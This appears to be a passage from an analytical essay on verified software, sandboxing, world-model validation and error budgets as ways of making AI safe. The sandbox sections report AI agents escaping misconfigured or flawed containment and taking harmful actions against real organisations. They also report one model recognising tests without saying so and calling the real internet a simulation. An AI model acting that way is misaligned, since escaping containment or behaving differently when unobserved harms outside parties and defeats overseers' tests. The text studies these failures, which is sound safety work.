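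The developers report no functional defect in the verified code since they completed the first proof in 2009. Over the same period, they found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, such as the multicore version. Even in the verified versions, they found small defects in every kind of code that the proofs assume is correct. These findings make the clean record more convincing because they show that the developers can find defects.

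A test of C compilers, the programs that turn C code into machine code, had a similar result. Fisher and colleagues describe how John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, found 325 bugs by feeding compilers random programs. Some were in CompCert, a verified compiler, but those were in an unverified part of the compiler and in its model of the hardware. Six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no errors in the middle part of CompCert, where every other compiler tested had some.

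### What the red teams tried

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up the HACMS programme to test whether verified software could protect vehicles from hackers. The attackers had to work remotely, but they had the complete design and source code. At the start, a professional red team spent six weeks on the vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. The team could take over a small quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer.

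Over the next 16 months, researchers rewrote most of the quadcopter's software. They proved that it was free of the memory errors that many attacks exploit, that it would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that it would eventually act on every valid message that reached it. The last guarantee doesn't help if an attacker jams the radio. The red team had another six weeks and couldn't break in.

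In the second, harder trial, the researchers added ordinary, unverified camera software to the quadcopter and used seL4 to separate it from the critical code. They did much the same with an unmanned Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. They gave the red team full administrator rights over the unverified part, as if the team had already broken in. After six weeks, the team still couldn't get out of that part or disturb the flight. During one flight test, its attack destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

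In the final phase, the researchers added a verified geofence, a program that overrides the controls to keep the helicopter within a set area. Malicious software, whether loaded by a disloyal mechanic or preinstalled on a camera, could not make the helicopter leave that area.

Fisher led HACMS, so this account is not impartial. The red team's failed attacks are only reassurance on their own, but the proofs also cover attacks nobody tried. The red team was still useful because it could look for attacks that the proofs assumed were impossible.

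### Which assumptions remained

HACMS excluded attacks that need physical access and assumed that the hardware was correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives a more detailed list of assumptions. The developers assume without proof that about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct. They also assume that the processor works as its formal model predicts and that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly. For the proofs to hold, devices that can write to memory without going through the processor must be absent or well behaved, because they could overwrite the kernel.

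The proof of confidentiality assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can leak. This assumption is known to be false because the model leaves out timing, and a program might infer a secret from how long an operation takes. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work on proofs that would cover timing, several processor cores and more of the hardware.

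Most of these premises are still far easier to check than a premise about society. A reviewer can read 340 lines of code and count the devices attached to a computer. Engineers can't rule out every failure, such as a cosmic ray changing the contents of memory, but they know what to check. The developers say the advantage is having a short list of specific assumptions to examine instead of thousands of lines of code.

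### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme based on the same ideas as the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues. In the original plan, set out in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), AI would help experts build a mathematical model of a real system, such as an electricity grid, a supply chain or a clinical trial. A "gatekeeper" would then let another AI control that system only within proven limits on risk. A simpler backup controller would handle cases the proof didn't cover.

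Dalrymple wanted proofs because tests cover only a finite set of questions, and users can put a system into endlessly many situations. But the plan limited its first applications to ones that scientists already understood well and could measure in detail, and that weren't too sensitive to small changes in their starting conditions. They also had to be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

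The programme changed direction in November 2025 because AI had improved faster than expected, as Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Developing specialised AI for the gatekeeper no longer seemed worthwhile, because general models would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall as a first demonstration, because the programme had to have an effect sooner, before AI changed society, and information technology gives faster feedback than physical industry.

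ARIA later cancelled its planned call for further projects on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page explains that the programme had hoped to show a safer way of deploying AI than giving the public general access to powerful models. That hope depended on the possibility that developers would not make dangerous models openly available, which events had ruled out. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The programme therefore turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where Ammann saw an urgent need and unusual potential.

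ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the same month, argues that defenders could gain the advantage in what it calls pure cyber, meaning attacks made only by "sending bits through wires". The ways to attack are bounded and can in principle be fully described. If a program is proven to meet its specification, an attacker has nothing left to find. HACMS had shown that this was possible, but at great cost. ARIA expects AI to do most of the work of finding proofs. Users don't have to trust that AI, because a small, simple program can check each proof.

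ARIA also accepts that a specification can be incomplete, a list of threats can omit real attacks, and assumptions can fail in use. It therefore planned eight-week cycles in which developers build and verify for six weeks and a red team attacks for one. By November 2026 it was funding eight projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents.

A world model of software also seems to need the least observation, though this is an inference and ARIA doesn't give it as a reason. Engineers modelling a power grid have to measure demand, weather and the state of the equipment, and anyone modelling how people react to an AI would have to watch people react to it. A program's rules are already in its code, so only the hardware it runs on needs measuring. The modellers don't have to predict the attacker, because the proof allows for any sequence of bits. If this inference is right, success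 in cybersecurity would be weak evidence that anyone can build a reliable world model of a grid, and almost no evidence that they can build one of a society.

Ammann hopes to extend the methods to hardware, energy, transport and medical devices, and eventually to scientific models of epidemics and the economy. For these scientific models, however, the thesis suggests it may be necessary to verify consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model can still be wrong, so the proof would no longer limit the chance of harm.

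### When the sandbox isn't closed

Checking every state in a sandbox is of little use if the agent can reach something outside it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during tests. The models were told to break into fictional targets and that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected.

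Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes a review of 141,006 test runs, of which six, or about 1 in 23,500, had entered outside systems. This rate is a poor guide to the risk of the next test. One wrong setting can give every run that uses it access to outside systems, so the runs were not independent trials of the sandbox.

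People could have checked the premise that failed. Anthropic acknowledges that testing every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem. To measure what the models could do, the company had also left out the usual safeguards, which it says is safe only if the test is properly contained. The test results and the decision to run the tests without other protection therefore relied on the same premise.

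A verified kernel would not necessarily have prevented this. ARIA excludes misconfiguration from pure cyber, along with tricking people, tampering with suppliers and physical leaks of information. It estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. seL4's verified set-up program deals with part of the problem by making the system match its written description, but it would still set up an internet connection if the description included one.

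Proof could be more useful against escapes like the one OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models got out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* describes a third kind of incident, in which no sandbox failed. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access during tests, and they took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

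### When behaviour changes outside

Behaviour in even a perfectly closed sandbox may poorly predict an agent's behaviour elsewhere, because the agent may act differently when it recognises a test. AISI calls this a key issue in evaluating models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious of its four cases, recognised at significant rates that it was being tested and did not always mention this in its reasoning.

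After the incidents, Anthropic recreated one of the scenarios in a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better in a real setting, or they might wrongly conclude that it was simulated too. In the original incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation despite clear evidence to the contrary. Anthropic suggests that models may tend to conclude this because so much of their training takes place in simulations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test.

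One response is to make tests harder to recognise. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describes simulated tasks whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from those of real use. Total variation distance shows how good the imitation would have to be. Suppose that transcripts show whether harm occurred, and that TV is the distance between test transcripts and real ones. The harm rate in use can then exceed the harm rate in tests by at most TV. The best possible judge, given equal numbers of both kinds, would classify transcripts correctly with probability

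(1 + TV)/2.

If the best possible judge is right 60% of the time when telling tests from real use, the total variation distance (TV) between them is 20%, so a harm rate of 0.1% in tests could be as high as 20.1% in use. Guaranteeing a rate below 0.2% would require even the best judge to be right less than 50.05% of the time. Souly's result comes from particular models, not the best possible judge, so it offers reassurance that the tests are realistic but doesn't bound the harm rate in use.

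An exhaustive check avoids this problem as long as the agent operates under the rules the developers checked. Because it covers every action the agent could take, it doesn't matter whether the agent believes the bank is real. But the check doesn't cover causes that the sandbox omits. For example, real customers might notice that the toy bank's reserve is down to six coins and ask for their money. If the bank has to pay, the reserve can fall to zero. If the software refuses, the reserve stays above five and the specification holds, but customers can't withdraw their savings. The developers would have to add withdrawals to the rules and decide what counts as harm to customers.

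### Keeping the AI inside

Developers could avoid the problem of transfer by never letting the AI act outside the sandbox. The guarantee would then cover the AI's real working conditions, as long as the sandbox contains it. But the AI is useful only if some output leaves the sandbox, and the value of the guarantee depends on what that output is.

If the output is a program with a proof, a checker can accept or reject it without any information about the AI that wrote it. The proof remains valid when the program leaves the sandbox, under the same assumptions about the hardware. This could be very valuable, as ARIA estimates that a robust defence against pure cyberattacks would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. The effects of advice on how to run a bank, however, depend on what people do with it. Limiting the AI to ten yes-or-no answers would leave only 1,024 possible outputs, few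 enough for people to consider each one, but they would still need a world model to predict the effects of each.

The HACMS geofence is a compromise for machines that have to act in the physical world. The helicopter's other software can be unpredictable, because a verified program limits where the helicopter can go. This prevents harms that depend on position, such as flying into an airport, but not harms within the permitted area, such as frightening a crowd. Nobody has defined an equivalent boundary for an AI that persuades, negotiates or trades.

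In a 2024 thesis, Dalrymple acknowledges that a safe system's safety doesn't matter if people won't accept it in place of less safe ones. Dalrymple roughly estimates that competing developers would have good reason to agree to restrict AI only if restricted AI provided more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI and made unrestricted AI safe to use within 15 years. Verified software might provide a substantial part of that value. But much of what people want from advanced AI, such as medical advice or help in running a company, works by changing what other people do, and nobody can write down all the rules of a sandbox that has to include those people.

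## Combining the substitutes in one safety argument

Developers whose AI has to work among people can't rely on a closed sandbox alone, so they will have to combine several substitutes. Learned simulators show how this might work. These world models generate video of what would follow from a policy's actions, and a judge, often another AI model, assesses from the video whether the policy succeeded. Developers already use them to compare robot policies and test driving software.

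### The admissibility ladder

In ordinary simulation testing, engineers test the policy and trust the simulator, because they built it from physics and checked it against measurements. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, point out that a learned simulator reverses this, because it is itself unchecked. Most driving simulators learn from recordings of human drivers, who seldom steer towards oncoming traffic, so they have little basis for predicting what happens when a new policy does.

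Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, adapted from the procedures engineers use to certify ordinary simulators. A simulator has to meet each level before it can claim the next:

- L0, generation quality: the video looks realistic and stays coherent. This supports no claim about safety.
- L1, action-robustness: different actions lead to correspondingly different videos, though the simulated response may still be wrong.
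- L2, declared envelope: the developers state the conditions and the length of rollout for which the simulator's responses match real behaviour. The simulator detects inputs outside these limits and refuses them.
- L3, attributable failures: when something goes wrong at or beyond the limits, the developers can tell whether the simulator or the policy was at fault.
- L4, validated transfer: within the limits, results in the simulator have a measured correlation with results in reality. Only then does a verdict count as evidence of safety.

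L2 combines several substitutes. Oefinger and colleagues suggest using conformal prediction and ensemble disagreement to detect unfamiliar inputs, and the refusal at L2 is a form of abstention. They acknowledge that nobody yet has an L2 method that works across different kinds of robot, and that the real failure data needed for L3 are scarce.

They tried the lower levels on two driving models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025, with 400 clips and eight possible manoeuvres:

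| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video, standard measure (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Distance from real video, more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Rollouts that carried out the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Rollouts that ended within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
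| Longest rollout with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Both models pass L1 because they carry out the right manoeuvre more often than the roughly one time in eight expected of a model that ignored its commands. But Vista produced more realistic images and followed commands less well. *World-in-World* (Zhang et al., 2026) likewise found that visual quality alone does not guarantee task success, and that controllability matters more. The two driving models differ in design, data and size, so the comparison shows that greater realism can accompany worse command-following, but not how often it does.

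Neither model has reached L2. Oefinger and colleagues compared each rollout with the commanded path, not with how a real car would have moved. Their limit of 1.8 metres is also generous. It is half the width of an American lane, so a car that far off centre is half in the next lane. Because the limit applies to the average, many rollouts can exceed it.

### Agreement with real results

The top level requires a forecasting record again, because somebody has to run policies in reality and compare the results with the simulated ones. Oefinger and colleagues give *WorldGym* as an example. Its video model started from real camera images and simulated three robot policies, and the simulated success rates correlated highly with the real ones. PaperNotes' summary, *WorldGym*, gives the figures for 17 tasks with ten trials each. OpenVLA succeeded in 70.6% of real trials and 67.4% of simulated ones,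 Octo in 20.0% and 23.8%, and RT-1-X in 18.5% and 15.5%. Across individual tasks, the correlation was 0.78. The simulator ranked all three policies correctly, but Octo and RT-1-X were only 1.5 points apart in reality, so the correct order of those two could be luck.

An earlier version of the work, Quevedo, Liang and Yang's *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025), used an ordinary software simulator as the reference. For a policy that had supplied some of the training data, the video model underestimated success rates on all four sets of tasks, for example giving 69% instead of 91%. When Quevedo and colleagues added random noise to the policy's actions, so that it nearly always failed, the model overestimated success rates, giving 50% instead of 9% for the mildest noise. The ranking was right in both tests, but the overestimates were for unfamiliar behaviour, where a safety check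 matters most.

*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) describes a rerun of the 17 tasks in five newer world models. When the models refined each image in ten steps, the correlation with real results was between 0.49 and 0.62. Reducing this to two steps, which takes less computing, widened the range to between 0.15 and 0.67. It also caused three of the five models to rank Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA had succeeded more than three times as often on the real robot.

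The judge adds its own errors. The rerun used Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, and the researchers checked it on 48 recordings of real robots. It recognised all 24 successes but also passed 6 of the 24 failures. At that rate, a policy that actually succeeds 20% of the time would score 40% even in a perfect simulator.

A high correlation can also hide a large error, because adding the same amount to every simulated success rate leaves the correlation unchanged. In *ProWorld* (2026), simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.95 across 12 combinations of policy and task. But on the best-fitting line, a policy that never succeeds in reality has a simulated success rate of about 10.5%. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an average error of 2.41 percentage points, which is small enough for choosing between policies but too large for a verifier that has to keep the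 failure rate below 0.1%.

Agreement also depends on which policies and tasks the testers compare. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits the simulator's errors. In *WorldFailBench* (2026), one world model's error about the stage at which policies fail was half as large for collecting clothes as for sweeping up trash, while another model's error was a third larger for collecting clothes.

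Even L4 offers only reassurance, because a correlation does not bound the probability of error. Developers could get a bound by treating each combination of policy and task as one calibration case for conformal prediction. With 12 cases, the highest coverage that gives a finite margin is 12/13, or about 92%. The bound would also require the next policy to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, and a policy trained inside the simulator would not be.

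### What counts as evidence

*Towards Safe World Models* follows an error through six stages, from the data to the feedback that updates the model. It separates how direct the evidence is from the level of outcome it concerns (the model, its planning, the system's behaviour or its operation). In one example, a robot loses track of a hidden obstacle. The model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and a delay leaves too little time to stop. Evidence about prediction alone can't show that this robot is safe, because the harm also depends on the planner and the delay.

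In a Stanford policy brief, *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) start instead from the model's intended use. They conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. They want policy to define how much real-world validation a system needs before deployment, however well it does in simulation. They also want independent evaluators to choose the test conditions as well as run the tests. Otherwise, an agency buying a self-driving shuttle may be unable to tell whether it is robust or does well only in conditions its maker selected.

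Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* sets out duties for whoever deploys a system. They must first establish that the learned environment is valid for the intended use. They must also keep a time-stamped record of what the system perceived, inferred and did, and be able to say who approved the evidence and who can stop the deployment.

The survey is more useful for finding which link in a system lacks evidence, while the Stanford documents are more useful for deciding who must supply that evidence and when. But Stanford Law School sets no acceptable error rate, so a developer could answer each of its questions with reassurance alone.

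### An error budget

An error budget sets a separate limit for each way a safety check can fail. Suppose the makers of the heating controller treat the house as a closed sandbox, in which only the boiler, the weather and the walls affect the temperature. The verifier approves a plan for the night only if every temperature in the conformal set is above 5 °C. If a detector flags the night as unfamiliar, a fallback takes over, and engineers have shown that this fallback keeps the pipes warm.

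The pipes can then freeze only if the house wasn't closed, if the night was unfamiliar and the detector missed it, or if the night was familiar but the temperature fell outside the set. On familiar nights, the set misses at most 1% of outcomes, plus the total variation distance between those nights and the calibration nights. The budget for one night might be:

| Source of error | Limit | Basis |
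|---|---|---|
| Temperature outside the conformal set | 1% | Calibration nights |
| Shift since calibration | 2% | Assumed limit on the distance |
| Unfamiliar night that the detector misses | 0.5% | 5% of nights unfamiliar, 10% of those missed |
| House not closed, for example an open window | 0.5% | 600 random inspections with no breach |
| Total | 4% | |

The total follows from the union bound. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities:

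P(A or B or C) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C).

If two events happen on the same night, the sum counts that night twice, so overlap can only make the true probability lower than the sum. The bound therefore holds whether or not the events are independent.

Some of the four limits are better supported than others. Calibration data support the 1%. The rule of three supports the figure for the windows with 95% confidence, if the inspectors would notice any breach. Only outcomes from the coming winter can establish the distance. Measuring the detector's miss rate requires examples of the unfamiliar nights. The calibrated robot detector described earlier had a limit on false alarms but none on misses.

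If the makers know nothing about the miss rate, they have to assume that the detector misses every unfamiliar night, which raises the third term to 5% and the total to 8.5%. This is still a guarantee, but the detector contributes nothing to it. If they also don't know how many nights will be unfamiliar, the third term could be anything up to 100%, and the sum no longer gives a limit, even if they cut the conformal error from 1% to 0.1%. The makers should work on the missing number first, even if another term is easier to improve.

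For a world model of society, at least two terms have no known upper limit: how often a powerful AI will create unfamiliar situations, and how likely an unlisted cause is to matter. The sum is therefore a guarantee only if these terms are small, which nobody can check in advance.

Even with a complete budget, the 4% applies only to a single night. Over a winter of 100 nights, the union bound gives 400%, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 100%. To keep the total for the winter to 1%, the makers can allow only 0.01% a night. If the four terms share this equally, the conformal term gets 0.0025%, and a finite set then requires at least 39,999 calibration nights, or about 400 winters.

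### When failure rates can be multiplied

The sum is for cases where any one failure can lead to harm. Developers may also have layers that all have to fail. Suppose a dangerous plan causes harm only if the world model predicts that it is safe, the detector raises no alarm and the sandbox lets the plan's effects out. If the layers fail on 1%, 5% and 2% of dangerous plans, multiplying gives 1 in 100,000. But the correct formula is

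P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The separate failure rates can replace the conditional ones only if the failures are independent. Otherwise, all three layers could fail together as often as the most reliable one fails, which is 1% of the time, or a thousand times the product of the three separate rates.

There are good reasons to expect the failures to coincide. When the world model misjudges a plan, a detector that uses the same encoder may also classify the plan as familiar. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a predictive model and an evaluating model can fail together when they share data and internal representations. In an example from Zhang, Wald and colleagues, a world model understates the risk of skidding in rain. A car that learns to drive in this model may drive too fast, and it will still score well if developers test it in the same model. The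 failures would coincide even more if an AI searched for plans that pass every check.

Testers can measure the conditional rates, but they need many more cases to do so. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most 5% of the plans the world model misjudges, they need about 60 such plans, and the detector must catch all of them. If the world model misjudges 1% of dangerous plans, testers have to try about 6,000 dangerous plans to find 60 that it misjudges. That might take an afternoon in a closed sandbox, but nobody could do it in an open society.

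### A new record from short forecasts

The missing numbers in the budget depend on outcomes, and developers could collect outcomes faster by making many short-term forecasts. Suppose a bank's customers get advice from an AI. Each morning, a world model issues 1,000 forecasts about the next 24 hours, such as how much money customers in each town will withdraw. The developers store the forecasts with the date and the model version, as Stanford Law School's record would require, and score them the next day. After a month they have 30,000 scored forecasts, soon enough to be useful even if they replace the model twice a year.

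The forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because one news story can cause errors in all of a day's forecasts. If errors on the same day have a correlation of 0.05, then by the formula for correlated forecasters, each day's 1,000 forecasts are equivalent to about 20 independent ones. The month's forecasts are then equivalent to about 590 independent ones, provided that the days are independent.

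This would still be a real forecasting record, with outcomes nobody knew beforehand. It would show whether the model's probabilities are calibrated a day ahead and which of two models forecasts better. It would also soon reveal a large change in how customers respond and provide fresh cases for conformal prediction. Because the verifier lets through only plans that the model predicts are safe, the record would directly test the predictions people rely on, but it would not show whether the blocked plans would have been harmless.

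Accurate forecasts a day ahead don't show that a model will be accurate years ahead, because small daily errors accumulate over a long plan. Any limit on the daily error would also have to hold in situations that arise only late in the plan, and no forecast from today's situation tests whether it does.

Slow effects are easy to miss. Suppose the AI's advice leads customers to move 0.02% of the deposits at other banks to one favoured bank every day. Ordinary fluctuations would hide the error in a daily forecast of no change, but after five years the other banks would have lost 31% of their deposits. A three-month forecast of no change would be off by about 1.8%, which is easier to notice. Developers should therefore also forecast weeks, months and years ahead, although five years of data provide only five separate one-year periods for testing. They could plot how the error grows with the horizon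 and extend the curve, but this would offer only some reassurance, because the curve might bend beyond the last point.

Catastrophes are harder still, and records of the milder events that come first may not help. Suppose a bank has heavy withdrawals on 36 days in ten years, or 3,650 days, and they never turn into a run. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the chance that heavy withdrawals turn into a run is 3/36, or about 8%. Multiplying this by the frequency of heavy withdrawals, 36/3,650, gives a limit of 3/3,650 a day, which still allows a 26% chance of a run within a year. Counting the days without a run gives the same limit, so the record of heavy withdrawals adds nothing. It would help if developers had separate evidence about how often heavy withdrawals turn into runs, for example from other banks, but that evidence might not apply to customers who all take advice from the same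 AI.

A short-horizon record is therefore most useful for deciding how much to let an AI do. Developers could begin with actions that people can reverse and whose effects appear within a day, then allow actions with slower effects as the outcomes of longer forecasts become known. They would still have no record for an action whose first serious error can't be undone.
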